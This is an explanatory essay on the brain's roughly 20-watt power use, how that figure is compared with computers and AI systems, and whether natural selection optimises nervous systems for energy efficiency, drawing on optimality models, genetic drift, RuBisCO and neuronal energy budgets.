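# Does evolution optimise brains for energy efficiency, and can brains be compared with computers?

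## What is compared when a brain is set beside a computer?

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, has about 86 billion nerve cells and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a small light bulb. The largest supercomputers use more than a million times as much power. Neuroscientists, chip designers and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have compared such figures for decades, often to predict what machines will be able to do, and have drawn opposite conclusions.

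One conclusion is that machines cannot match the brain, at least with anything like present technology. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) call the energy needs of current chips "a significant if not insurmountable barrier" to general machine intelligence. Their most generous estimate is that a machine would need about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States to outdo just one human brain.

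The other conclusion is that the brain proves intelligence is possible with little energy. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) responded to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had compared a 10-watt brain with a hypothetical 10-terawatt computer. Sandberg argued that the brain's energy use is "merely a proof of existence" for systems that effective, and that other systems might do the same mental work with far less energy. Dickman (2025), in *Neuromorphic computing*, describes researchers at Los Alamos and other American laboratories who treat 20 watts as a design goal for AI.

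Both conclusions start from nearly the same fact about the brain. The disagreement is about what to compare the brain with and what the resulting ratio implies.

### Neurons, parameters and units

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and may send one of its own. At rest, its interior sits about 70 millivolts below the fluid outside, because molecular pumps in the membrane push sodium ions out and pull potassium ions in. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. Together they can raise it past a threshold, which *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) puts at about −54 millivolts. Channels in the membrane then open, sodium rushes in and the voltage jumps to about +40 millivolts. This brief pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to the synapses,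 the junctions through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that shifts the next cell's voltage, and learning can change the size of that shift.

Afterwards the pumps have to move the ions back. The pumps run on ATP, a molecule that cells make from glucose and oxygen and use as fuel. Ions also leak between spikes, so a silent neuron uses energy too.

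The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid, though many texts still round it to 100 billion. Synapse numbers are only estimates. Dickman gives 100 trillion (10¹⁴), while Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989) uses 10¹⁵, and this tenfold difference carries over into any calculation that starts from synapses.

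An artificial neuron is much simpler. It multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights make up most of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Training sets the parameters by running the network on examples and correcting its errors. Inference is running the trained model. People often liken a parameter to a synapse, because both fix how strongly one unit affects another. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out much of what synapses do. For example, a living synapse also strengthens or weakens for 10 to 100 milliseconds after use, which lets it filter sequences of signals. Artificial networks generally lack this property.

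These comparisons often use joules, which measure energy, and watts, which measure the rate of energy use. One watt is one joule per second, so using 20 watts for an hour takes 72,000 joules, or 20 watt-hours.

Computer speed is usually measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers with a floating decimal point. Frontier, the fastest supercomputer when Stiefel and Coggan wrote, performed 1.685 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 21 million watts. A brain does no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure given for one is an estimate of something else. One kind of estimate, used in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is the FLOP/s a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to perform the same tasks.

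### Twenty watts, twelve or ten

Physiologists calculate the brain's power use from its oxygen consumption. They multiplied the difference in oxygen content between blood entering and leaving the brain by the blood flow, and found that the brain consumes about 3.5 millilitres of oxygen per 100 grams per minute. BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* quotes the physiologist Louis Sokoloff, who put the total for a 1,400-gram brain at 49 millilitres a minute, almost 20 per cent of what the whole body uses at rest.

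There are two ways to estimate the brain's power in watts. The quicker is to take a fifth of the body's power, which gives 20 watts if the body runs on 100, or 23 watts on a diet of 2,400 kilocalories a day. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain* collects derivations of this kind. The more direct way is to calculate it from the brain's oxygen consumption. Burning a mole of glucose releases 2,801 kilojoules and consumes six moles of oxygen, which is about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so the brain's 49 millilitres a minute correspond to 17 watts. Both results round to about 20 watts.

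The lower figures mostly count only the energy that cells capture as ATP. A cell cannot use all the heat of combustion of glucose, and Georgiev and colleagues estimate that only 1,235 of the 2,801 kilojoules reach the neuron's machinery through ATP. On that basis they put the brain's power at 9.6 watts. Counting the full energy of the glucose would give about 22 watts. Levy and Calvert (2021) trace the losses in more detail in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. As *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) summarises their results, 17.0 watts of glucose enter the brain, about 11 per cent of that stays unoxidised, 8.89 watts leave as heat, and 6.19 watts remain as ATP.

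Merkle reached 10 watts by another route. He started from a total of 25 watts and rounded it down because he judged, without measuring, that a significant fraction does no useful computation. Levy and Calvert define computation much more narrowly. In a draft of *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they assign 0.1 watts of ATP to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to sending signals over long distances.

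The figure of 17 to 20 watts seems the right one to compare with a mains-powered computer, because the computer's electricity use also includes its waste heat. Comparing the brain's ATP with the computer's mains supply would leave out the brain's conversion losses but include the computer's. This factor of two matters little when the claimed gap is a millionfold or more, but it can decide the comparison when the two sides are close.

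### Output and boundary

Efficiency is useful output divided by energy input, so calculating it requires deciding what counts as output and where the system ends. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) makes the choice of output explicit by defining Φ = P / I, where P is the power a system draws and I is a measure of its intelligence, so a lower Φ is better. A meter can measure P, but whoever makes the comparison has to choose a measure for I, and a different choice may reverse the ranking of the same two systems.

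Sandberg gives an example in which a computer uses far less energy than a brain. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. In that hour a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules, while a 150-watt laptop processor would use 0.15 joules even if the job took a full millisecond. If the task is instead to produce a second of activity in brain tissue, in fine biological detail, Stiefel and Coggan estimate that living brains use at least 9 × 10⁸ times less energy than a supercomputer needs to simulate it.

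Changing what is counted can reverse which of the two uses less energy, even when the output is the same. Suppose a programmer takes four hours over a task that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software largely on its own, can also complete. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, lists 150 watt-hours for one delegated task, including the servers and their cooling. This figure is uncertain because analysts calculated it from the amount of text the models processed instead of metering it. The programmer's energy use depends on how much of the person is counted, for example the brain alone or the whole body.

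| What counts as the programmer | Power | Energy over four hours | Which uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra brain activity for the task | about 1 W | 4 Wh | Programmer |
| Whole brain | 20 W | 80 Wh | Programmer |
| Whole body | 100 W | 400 Wh | Agent |

The 1 watt is derived from the finding that effortful tasks raise the brain's energy consumption by only about 5 per cent above rest. The finding comes from a review by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, reported in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* The 1-watt row is the relevant one for an employer who wonders whether handing the task to a computer would save energy, because the programmer goes on living and eating either way. For someone who wants to know how much energy it takes to keep a thinking person alive, the relevant figure is the whole body's consumption, since the brain can't work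 without a heart and lungs.

A computer's energy use also depends on what is counted. Bahi notes that Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, but only 0.10 for just the chips working on the prompt, without the rest of the server, the idle machines and the cooling. Neither figure includes training. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has widened what is counted for humans by remarking that "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", as Afifi-Sabet (2026) reports in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman*. If the comparison includes the energy used to raise a person, it must also include the energy used to train the model, and each has to be spread over all the work it later makes possible.

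A comparison can easily include the energy a brain uses for a function but leave out what that function produces. *More than MACs* (2025) divides the brain's power by speaking rates of 100 to 300 words a minute and arrives at a median of 6 joules per word. By this measure, language models on ordinary graphics chips do as well or better. The calculation includes the energy used for sight, hearing and regulating the body, which is reasonable because a brain cannot switch these off. But it counts only words as output, even though the brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive, and a language model does none of these.

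### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments from the 20 watts often run together a claim about evolution, a claim about measurement and a claim about what machines can achieve.

"We have evolved to maximize information transmission per ATP spent", the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey told Quanta Magazine. Comparing a brain with a computer cannot test this claim, because the comparison doesn't show whether natural selection caused the brain's efficiency. Even if the claim is true, the brain could still be far less efficient than physics allows. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation achieves 10⁸ times fewer bits per joule than the ideal.

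Some writers also claim that brains and machines differ by a specific factor. Chiel and colleagues give a factor of more than a million, but this is the ratio of the largest supercomputer's power consumption to a brain's, and it doesn't account for the output of either. Zimmer (2006), in *You're a Dim Bulb*, reports a comparison by the bioengineer Kwabena Boahen between a 10-watt brain and an equally powerful computer using 1 gigawatt, a factor of 10⁸. Krauss gives 10¹². Stiefel and Coggan reach 2.7 × 10¹³ after correcting for the slowness of the simulation behind their estimate.

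Such factors depend heavily on how many operations per second the brain is assumed to perform. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the brain at 10¹⁸ operations per second on 25 watts, which is about 500,000 times as many operations per joule as the Frontier supercomputer. Merkle's estimates, however, ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and his lowest value reduces the brain's advantage over Frontier to a factor of five. The operations also differ in type, since Merkle counted events in nerve tissue and Frontier's rating counts floating-point operations. Sandberg complained that assuming a number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want".

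The two conclusions drawn from the brain's 20 watts about what machines can achieve each need a further premise. Stiefel and Coggan assume that equal intelligence requires an equal amount of computation, however the machine is built. Sandberg denies this, arguing that a machine might work directly with compact, high-level representations and skip most of the computation that billions of spikes carry out. The optimists at Los Alamos assume that engineers can reproduce in hardware whatever makes living tissue so energy-efficient. Measurements of the brain's power use are not evidence for or against either assumption.

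Chiel and colleagues make all three claims in a few pages. They observe that evolution eliminates organisms that chronically use more energy than they take in, cite the 20 watts and the million-fold gap, and advise engineers to look to neurobiology for ways to save energy. The advice may well be good, but it doesn't need the evolutionary premise, since a brain that was efficient by accident would be just as worth copying. Eliminating those organisms also shows only that the survivors took in enough energy to run their brains, not that selection made those brains use as little energy as possible.

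Even if a computer is correctly estimated to need many times a brain's power, that only makes it more expensive to run, unless the factor is extremely large. A machine that needed a thousand times the brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, and its owner could pay for the electricity. At a factor of 10¹², it would draw 20 terawatts, which is roughly the consumption of all humanity by Krauss's estimate, and nobody could run it.

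## Does natural selection optimise for energy efficiency?

The claim that evolution made brains energy-efficient has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that evolution minimises the energy a brain uses per computation, so that a 20-watt brain is about as energy-efficient as living tissue can be. Padamsey's remark about maximising information per ATP comes close to this. The weak form is that a brain's energy use is one drawback among several, and that selection favours reducing it only when the organism gains more from the saving than it loses in exchange.

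Biologists often state the claim in words that fit both the strong and weak forms. Laughlin (2012), in *Energy efficiency and the design of brains*, argues that energy consumption limits signal traffic in the brain and infers a "powerful pressure to evolve energy efficient designs". An equally powerful pressure can still oppose it. Treating the brain as a limit on what machines could achieve requires at least the strong form, because under the weak form a brain may waste a lot of energy for reasons that don't apply to a machine.

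### Energy as a cost

Natural selection acts on fitness, the expected reproductive success of a genotype. An animal whose brain uses less energy can put the difference into growth or offspring, or survive on less food, so using less energy usually raises fitness. But a mutation that saves energy might also make the animal slower to notice a predator, which lowers fitness. *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, by McNamara, Houston and Collins, compares such effects by measuring each as a change in reproductive value, roughly the number of descendants an animal can still expect.

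For single cells, biologists can quantify both the energy a trait uses and the benefit it brings. *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits* (Schavemaker and Lynch, 2025) sets the fitness of the ancestral cell at 1 and that of a cell with a new trait at 1 − C + s, where C is the fraction of the cell's energy budget that the trait takes up and s is the benefit. Building flagella, the whip-like threads with which many cells swim, mostly takes between 0.1 and 40 per cent of the budget. For a model alga that swims up for light and down for nitrogen, s is many times larger than C. Among cells that feed on nutrients spread evenly through the water, only large ones gain enough by swimming for s to match or exceed C.

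The fittest design is generally not the most efficient one. Suppose that a brain using an amount of energy E brings a fitness benefit of 2√E, so that returns diminish, and that each unit of energy used reduces fitness by one unit. The net gain, 2√E − E, is greatest at E = 1, where the brain yields 2 units of benefit per unit of energy. With a quarter of that energy, it would be twice as efficient, yielding 4 units of benefit per unit of energy, but the net gain would fall from 1 to 0.75. Selection would therefore favour the less efficient brain. In general, selection favours saving energy only up to the point where saving another joule would lose as much benefit as the joule is worth in fitness.

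The strong claim follows in one special case. If a mutation lets the brain do the same computation with less energy, and doesn't change its speed, reliability, size or development, the saving is a benefit with no drawback. How often such mutations arise is an empirical question, and energy use is rarely the only thing that changes. Schavemaker and Lynch describe an experiment in which researchers made the bacterium *E. coli* produce its lactose-digesting proteins when there was no lactose to digest. Growth slowed more than expected from the extra energy use alone, possibly because the surplus proteins also interfered with other processes in the cell.

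A solution that uses more energy can also persist because the more efficient one is unavailable to the organism. Water constantly seeps into cells that live in fresh water. Schavemaker and Lynch estimate that a small alga that divides once a day would use 2.75 × 10⁷ ATP per second to resist this with a rigid wall, or 3.78 × 10⁷ to pump the water out. Some cells live in ways that rule out a wall, so they have to use the pump.

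### Optimality models and their critics

Biologists use optimality models to make predictions about such trade-offs. The modeller lists the organism's options and constraints and chooses a currency, the quantity to be maximised, such as number of offspring or energy gained per hour. The modeller then works out which option scores highest and compares it with what real organisms do. When the best option depends on what others are doing, the modeller looks instead for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can displace once most of the population follows it.

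The biologists Geoff Parker and John Maynard Smith defended these models as a way to test ideas about constraints, and denied that they were meant to show that selection produces optimal solutions. On this view, when a prediction fails, the modeller learns that the assumptions about what selection optimises, or about the constraints, were wrong. If a model correctly predicted some feature of the brain by minimising energy, that would be good evidence that energy had mattered in its evolution. It would not show that no better brain is possible, because the optimum is only the best of the options the modeller considered.

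Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, attacked the way biologists used such reasoning. They argued that "adaptationists" split an organism into separate traits and propose a story about how each is useful. According to the paper, adaptationists recognise only one limit on perfection, a trade-off between competing demands of selection, so they explain imperfections as adaptations too. The spandrels of the title are the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on arches. Any dome on arches leaves them, but in St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the spaces for the mosaics. Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, said that the paper opposed the notion that selection is "effectively responsible for everything in the form of organisms". It did not attack natural selection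 itself.

Applied to the brain's energy use, this criticism suggests several explanations besides selection for efficiency:

- **Constraint.** Nerve cells send signals by moving ions through membranes in salt water. No mutation will give an animal copper wires.
- **By-product.** If the width of the birth canal keeps heads small, the smaller brain also uses less energy, even if the saving had no effect on fitness.
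- **History.** The nerve that controls most muscles of the larynx runs from the brain down into the chest and back up to the throat, a detour of several metres in a giraffe. It follows a path laid down in fish-like ancestors, and the animal has to build and maintain the extra length.
- **Local optima.** Selection favours changes that help immediately. If every small change to a design makes it worse, a much better design may remain out of reach.

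Optimality modellers can reply that selection usually overcomes such obstacles when a trait matters enough. In *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) identify this as the reason for studying traits without their genetics: selection "will overcome any genetic or developmental constraints" on an important trait. This is plausible for a simple quantity such as the ratio of sons to daughters, but less plausible for the basic signalling machinery of neurons, which has to keep working through every intermediate step of its evolution.

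Gould and Lewontin's point also applies to the weak claim. If a defender answers every example of waste by supposing a hidden benefit, no observation can count against the claim. The claim is testable only when someone measures the energy a trait uses separately from its benefit, as in the work on flagella.

### How small a saving can selection preserve?

Even a mutation that saves energy and has no drawbacks may fail to spread. Which genes reach the next generation depends partly on luck, such as which animals happen to drown before breeding. Geneticists call the resulting fluctuations genetic drift, and it is stronger in small populations. They describe its strength using the effective population size, Nₑ, which is the size of an idealised population with as much drift as the real one. A common estimate for humans is about 10,000, because our ancestors were few for most of their history.

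If a mutation's selective advantage is below roughly 1/Nₑ, or 1/(2Nₑ) by a common convention for organisms with two copies of each gene, whether it spreads depends mostly on chance. The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch concluded that selection can refine a trait only until the remaining improvements are too small to overcome drift, a limit he called the drift barrier.

There is reasonable evidence that selection optimises genomes less well in species with small effective populations. *GTDrift*, a database for studying the effects of drift, cites crustaceans in which such species have larger genomes than their close relatives. Mutation rates, which selection should push down, are two to three orders of magnitude higher in vertebrates than in single-celled organisms with huge populations. However, *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* cautions that this theory may not explain the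 differences among mammals, whose effective populations vary much less.

Applying the barrier to energy requires converting an energy saving into a selective advantage. A lecture from Arizona State University (2022) does this for cells that divide in two. If a cell needs energy C to divide and a new trait requires a small extra amount c, each division takes longer by the fraction c/C. The resulting disadvantage per generation is ln 2 × c/C, or about 0.7 × c/C. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation* (2018) supports a similar proportionality using models of whole organisms, with resting metabolism as the total energy use.

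For a rough human example, suppose that fitness changes in direct proportion to the energy budget. The brain takes about 20 per cent of the body's resting energy, so a mutation that saves 1 per cent of the brain's energy saves 0.2 per cent of the body's, which gives it an advantage of about 2 × 10⁻³. A mutation that saves 0.01 per cent of the brain's energy has an advantage of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With an effective population of 10,000, the threshold 1/(2Nₑ) is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the first mutation's advantage is well above the threshold and the second's is below it.

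The threshold isn't sharp. According to a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a single new mutation eventually spreads to the whole population with probability (1 − e⁻²ˢ)/(1 − e⁻⁴ᴺˢ), where s is the advantage of carrying one copy and N is the effective population size. The table compares this probability with that of a mutation that has no effect.

| Effect on the brain's energy use | Selective advantage s | Chance of spreading, relative to a neutral mutation |
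|---|---|---|
| Saves 1% | 2 × 10⁻³ | 80 times |
| Saves 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 times |
| Saves 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.45 times |
| Wastes 0.01% | −2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.65 times |
| Wastes 0.1% | −2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.003 times |

Selection would almost always remove a mutation that wasted a thousandth of the brain's energy. A mutation that wasted a ten-thousandth would spread about two-thirds as often as a harmless one. The threshold is 0.025 per cent of the brain's energy, or 5 milliwatts, which is about what 20 million neurons use on average.

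Selection can therefore tune any single feature fairly finely despite drift. Small losses can still add up. A thousand wastes of 0.01 per cent would use a tenth of the brain's energy, and selection would oppose each of them only weakly. The threshold also depends on how much saving energy raises fitness. If food was usually plentiful, and a 1 per cent saving in the body's energy raised fitness by only 0.1 per cent, the threshold would rise tenfold, to 0.25 per cent of the brain's energy.

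Work on single genes shows the same limit in other species. Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, estimated the energy cells use to copy a gene and make its RNA and protein, and found that it is generally a smaller fraction of the energy budget in larger cells. In *E. coli*, an accidental second copy of a gene uses enough energy for selection to act against it. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis*, many genes use so little energy that selection against a useless copy is too weak to overcome genetic drift, so the copy can persist.

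Martin (2026) disputes these energy figures in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*. He argues that Lynch's estimates would require *E. coli* to obtain about 120 ATP from each glucose molecule, which he calls thermodynamically impossible. If he is right, genes probably use less energy than Lynch and Marinov calculated, and even more waste would escape selection. The brain example doesn't depend on this dispute, because its 20 per cent figure comes from measured oxygen consumption.

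### Efficiency and power

An organism can also benefit by taking in more energy. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, Alfred Lotka (1922) argued that natural selection tends to maximise the flow of energy through living systems, "so far as compatible with the constraints". He thought efficiency was decisive only when the energy supply is limited. Where organisms can reach new sources, efficiency still helps, but if two species are equally efficient, the one better at tapping those sources will win. An animal whose brain uses 5 watts more than a rival's may well be fitter if that brain helps it find an extra 10 watts' worth of food.

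In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton developed this idea into what became the maximum power principle. They argued that selection favours systems that deliver the most useful power, and that such systems run at about half the highest possible efficiency (Hall and McWhirter, 2023, *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*).

A battery connected to a motor or some other load shows where the half comes from. Let the battery have voltage V and internal resistance r, and let the load have resistance R. The current is V/(r + R), and the fraction of the battery's energy that reaches the load is η = R/(r + R). The rest heats the battery. Multiplying the square of the current by R gives the useful power, which can be written as

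P = (V²/r) × η(1 − η).

The power delivered to the load is zero when η is 0, because all the energy heats the battery, and approaches zero as η approaches 1, because hardly any current flows. It is greatest when η = ½. At 90 per cent efficiency the load receives 36 per cent of the maximum power, and at 99 per cent it receives 4 per cent. The total flow of energy out of the battery, (V²/r)(1 − η), is greatest at zero efficiency, so Odum and Pinkerton had to specify *useful* power where Lotka had written of energy flux.

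The figure of 50 per cent holds when flow is proportional to the force that drives it, as it is for current in a simple circuit. Odum and Pinkerton also used the example of a heavy basket that pulls up a lighter one over a pulley. Hall and McWhirter put the best load at about half the driving weight, but Newton's laws give 62 per cent if the baskets start from rest and there is no friction. More generally, a machine can convert all the available energy into work only if it has unlimited time, and any finite deadline makes some loss unavoidable (Physics Today, 1984). An animal escaping from a predator can't wait for the most efficient computation.

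The maximum power principle remains contested as a law of evolution. Hall and McWhirter, who support it, report that Odum himself thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly. They cite a survey of a mountain forest in Puerto Rico, where net photosynthesis, their measure of useful power, peaked at an intermediate altitude. This fits the principle but is weak evidence for it, because photosynthesis and respiration both change with altitude and could produce a peak without selection for power. A more direct test would compare competing variants in the same place.

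Critics have also questioned the physics. In the early 1990s, Månsson and McGlade criticised Odum's use of energy concepts, and *Toward a more holistic ecology, and science* (1993) defended him against the charge that those concepts were "wholly discredited". *What did Lotka really say?* argues that later writers restated Lotka's principle in terms that match it only under strict extra conditions. The trade-off between speed and efficiency is well-established physics, but it doesn't imply that selection always favours maximum power. Where food is scarce, a slower and more efficient organism may leave more descendants.

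### Photosynthesis and RuBisCO

Odum took up the subject because he wondered why photosynthesis is so inefficient. Plants store at best a few per cent of the solar energy that reaches them. If evolution minimised energy use per unit of output wherever energy matters, photosynthesis should be among the clearest examples, because it feeds almost all life and selection has had billions of years to improve it.

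Part of the loss comes from RuBisCO, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide for building sugars. In plants, each active site handles only a few molecules per second, which is very slow for an enzyme. It also sometimes picks up oxygen instead, and the plant then spends energy salvaging the product and loses some of the carbon it had already captured. *Directions for Optimization of Photosynthetic Carbon Fixation* (Cummins, Kannappan and Gready, 2018) calls these features an enigma, given how strong the pressure for efficiency ought to be.

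One explanation is that RuBisCO is already close to the best available compromise between speed and selectivity. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small molecules with few features for an enzyme to recognise. RuBisCO may be able to distinguish them only by binding the six-carbon intermediate tightly, which would slow the next step. Early comparisons between species showed this trade-off. They also showed that species which concentrate carbon dioxide around the enzyme, and so need less selectivity, tend to have faster versions. *Breaking the rules of Rubisco catalysis* identifies these observations as the origin of the hypothesis that RuBisCO is already optimised. If the hypothesis is correct, no change could improve one property without harming another, and RuBisCO would be slow and error-prone even though selection had optimised it.

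Later studies have weakened this case. Related species share many traits through common descent, so treating them as independent data points can make a trade-off look stronger than it is. *Rubisco Adaptation Is More Limited by Phylogenetic Constraint Than by Catalytic Trade-off* corrected for this. The strongest trade-off it found was between rubisco's speed and its affinity for carbon dioxide, and variation in one explained only 21 to 37 per cent of the variation in the other. Shared ancestry limited the enzyme's adaptation more than these trade-offs did.

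The enzyme also still seems to be improving. According to *Rubisco is evolving for improved catalytic efficiency and CO2 assimilation in plants*, the gene for its large subunit, which carries the active site, has evolved towards better catalysis, but more slowly than over 98 per cent of other gene and protein sequences. Its evolution may be slow partly because the enzyme has to remain stable, be produced in large amounts and fit the helper proteins that assemble it.

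RuBisCO's history may also explain part of its tendency to react with oxygen. The enzyme arose when the atmosphere contained little oxygen, so there was no advantage in distinguishing it from carbon dioxide. *Biochemical characterization of predicted Precambrian RuBisCO* reports that reconstructed ancient forms of the enzyme had a selectivity for carbon dioxide over oxygen of about 50. This is similar to the value in living bacteria, while land plants typically reach 70 to 100. Selection has thus improved the enzyme's selectivity since oxygen became abundant, but has at most doubled it over a very long time.

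The chemical trade-off is probably real, and RuBisCO may be near the best that small changes to its present structure can achieve, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the best possible enzyme. Maize and some other plants reduce the oxygen problem by using extra ATP to concentrate carbon dioxide around RuBisCO. The benefit outweighs the energy used in hot, bright conditions, but often doesn't in cool or shady ones. The weak claim predicts this pattern. The case counts against the strong claim, even though the pressure to save energy is about as great here as anywhere in biology.

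## What is the evidence that nervous systems were selected to save energy?

Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) come close to the strong claim in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* when they write that "nature has optimized" the networks of the cerebral cortex within the limits of geometry, biophysics and energy. Neurons are good for testing this because physiologists can estimate how many ATP molecules a cell uses for energy and, in some cells, also measure its output in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

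### Energy budgets

Neuroscientists estimate how much energy a spike uses by counting ions. The membrane's pumps use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they remove, so the sodium that enters during a spike determines how much ATP the spike uses. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, made this count for rodents. They calculated the least sodium that could produce a spike's change in voltage and multiplied it by four, because squid axons let in about four times the minimum. They added the ions that flow at the synapses the spike reaches and the steady leak in silent cells. At an average of 4 spikes per second, spikes used 47 per cent of the energy for signalling, the currents they set off in receiving neurons used 34 per cent, and maintaining the resting voltage used 13 per cent. One more spike per second in every neuron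 would raise oxygen consumption by 145 millilitres per 100 grams per hour, about two-thirds of the total consumption of 100 grams of human brain.

*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) scaled these figures up to the human cortex, where neurons have longer fibres and more synapses. A spike there uses about 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP, of which 2.2 × 10⁹ go to pumping ions. The cortex's glucose consumption supplies about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP a minute. Ion pumps use half of that, mostly to maintain the resting voltages of neurons and of glia, the brain's supporting cells. This leaves the pumps 3.9 × 10²⁰ ATP a minute for spikes, or about 3.4 × 10⁸ per second for each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. That is enough for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second, or about one every six seconds.

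A neuron engaged in a task may fire at 50 spikes per second. On Lennie's energy budget, only one neuron in 312 could do so at any moment, even if all the others were silent. If the average rate rose to 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second it would use more than the whole body normally does.

These budgets are rough. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the squid's factor of four with 1.24, a value from mammalian cortical neurons. This lowered the estimated share of energy used by spikes from 47 to 21 per cent and raised the share used by synaptic receptors from 34 to 50 per cent. Their total for rat cortex is still lower than the measured energy use, probably because nobody knows exactly how much energy cells use for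 anything other than signalling. Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, estimated that non-signalling processes use about half of the brain's energy, and found that much of this goes to rebuilding the cells' internal skeleton and making fats.

Lennie's conclusion still holds after the correction. With the lower factor, a spike in a human neuron would use about 1.8 × 10⁹ ATP molecules, and the firing rate that the available energy could support would rise only to about 0.22 spikes per second. When Lennie set several uncertain quantities to relatively extreme values, all of which lowered the energy used per spike or raised the energy available, he got 0.94 spikes per second.

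The low firing rate that the energy supply allows does not show that neurons are efficient, since less efficient neurons would be limited to even fewer spikes. But Lennie's energy budget suggests that small savings could matter. Reversing the ion flows from spikes uses 13 per cent of the cortex's energy, and the cortex uses 44 per cent of the brain's. A mutation that reduced the energy per cortical spike by half a per cent would therefore save about 0.03 per cent of the brain's energy, just above the minimum estimated in the previous section for selection to overcome genetic drift. This supports the premise, shared by the strong and weak claims, that energy use affects fitness, but it doesn't favour either claim.

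### Sparse coding and bits per joule

A brain can save energy by using a sparse code, in which only a small fraction of the neurons are active at any moment. Levy and Baxter asked in 1996 which fraction would convey the most bits per joule. Suppose that a silent neuron uses 1 unit of energy, an active one uses r units, and each neuron is active with probability p, independently of the others. The information per neuron is then

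H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

and the average energy per neuron is 1 − p + rp. The ratio of information to energy is greatest when p = (1 − p)ʳ. If activity takes no extra energy, so that r = 1, half of the neurons should be active. Lennie estimates that a strong signal, ten spikes in a fifth of a second, uses more than 100 times as much energy as staying at rest for that time. With r = 100, the best fraction is about 3.3 per cent. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 neurons.

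| Neurons active | Information (bits) | Energy (units) | Bits per 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 1,099 | 10 |
| 1% | 81 | 1,990 | 41 |
| 3.3% | 209 | 4,267 | 49 |
| 10% | 469 | 10,900 | 43 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 50,500 | 20 |

With half of the neurons active, the group conveys almost five times as much information as at the optimum, but uses twelve times as much energy. The optimum is close to what Lennie inferred for visual cortex under strong stimulation, where 1.6 to 4 per cent of neurons could be active at once. The whole cortex could not sustain this level at once. If 3 per cent of the neurons in each active area were firing strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active at a time.

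The agreement is only weak evidence for the strong claim. The peak is broad, and any fraction from 1 to 10 per cent achieves more than 80 per cent of the best ratio. Physiologists also already knew that most cortical neurons fire rarely, so a modeller could try different assumptions until one of them gave that result. Sparse codes may also exist for reasons other than saving energy. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had proposed sparse codes decades earlier on quite different grounds, and sparse patterns overlap less, which makes it easier to store many memories without confusing them.

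### Fly eyes

Physiologists can estimate both energy use and information in the same cell of a fly's eye. Fly photoreceptors respond to changes in brightness with small, continuous changes in voltage rather than spikes, and ions flow through their membranes all the time. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that a blowfly photoreceptor uses between one million and ten million ATP molecules per bit, while a single synapse can transmit a bit using about ten thousand. They concluded that several weak channels use less energy to convey information than one strong channel.

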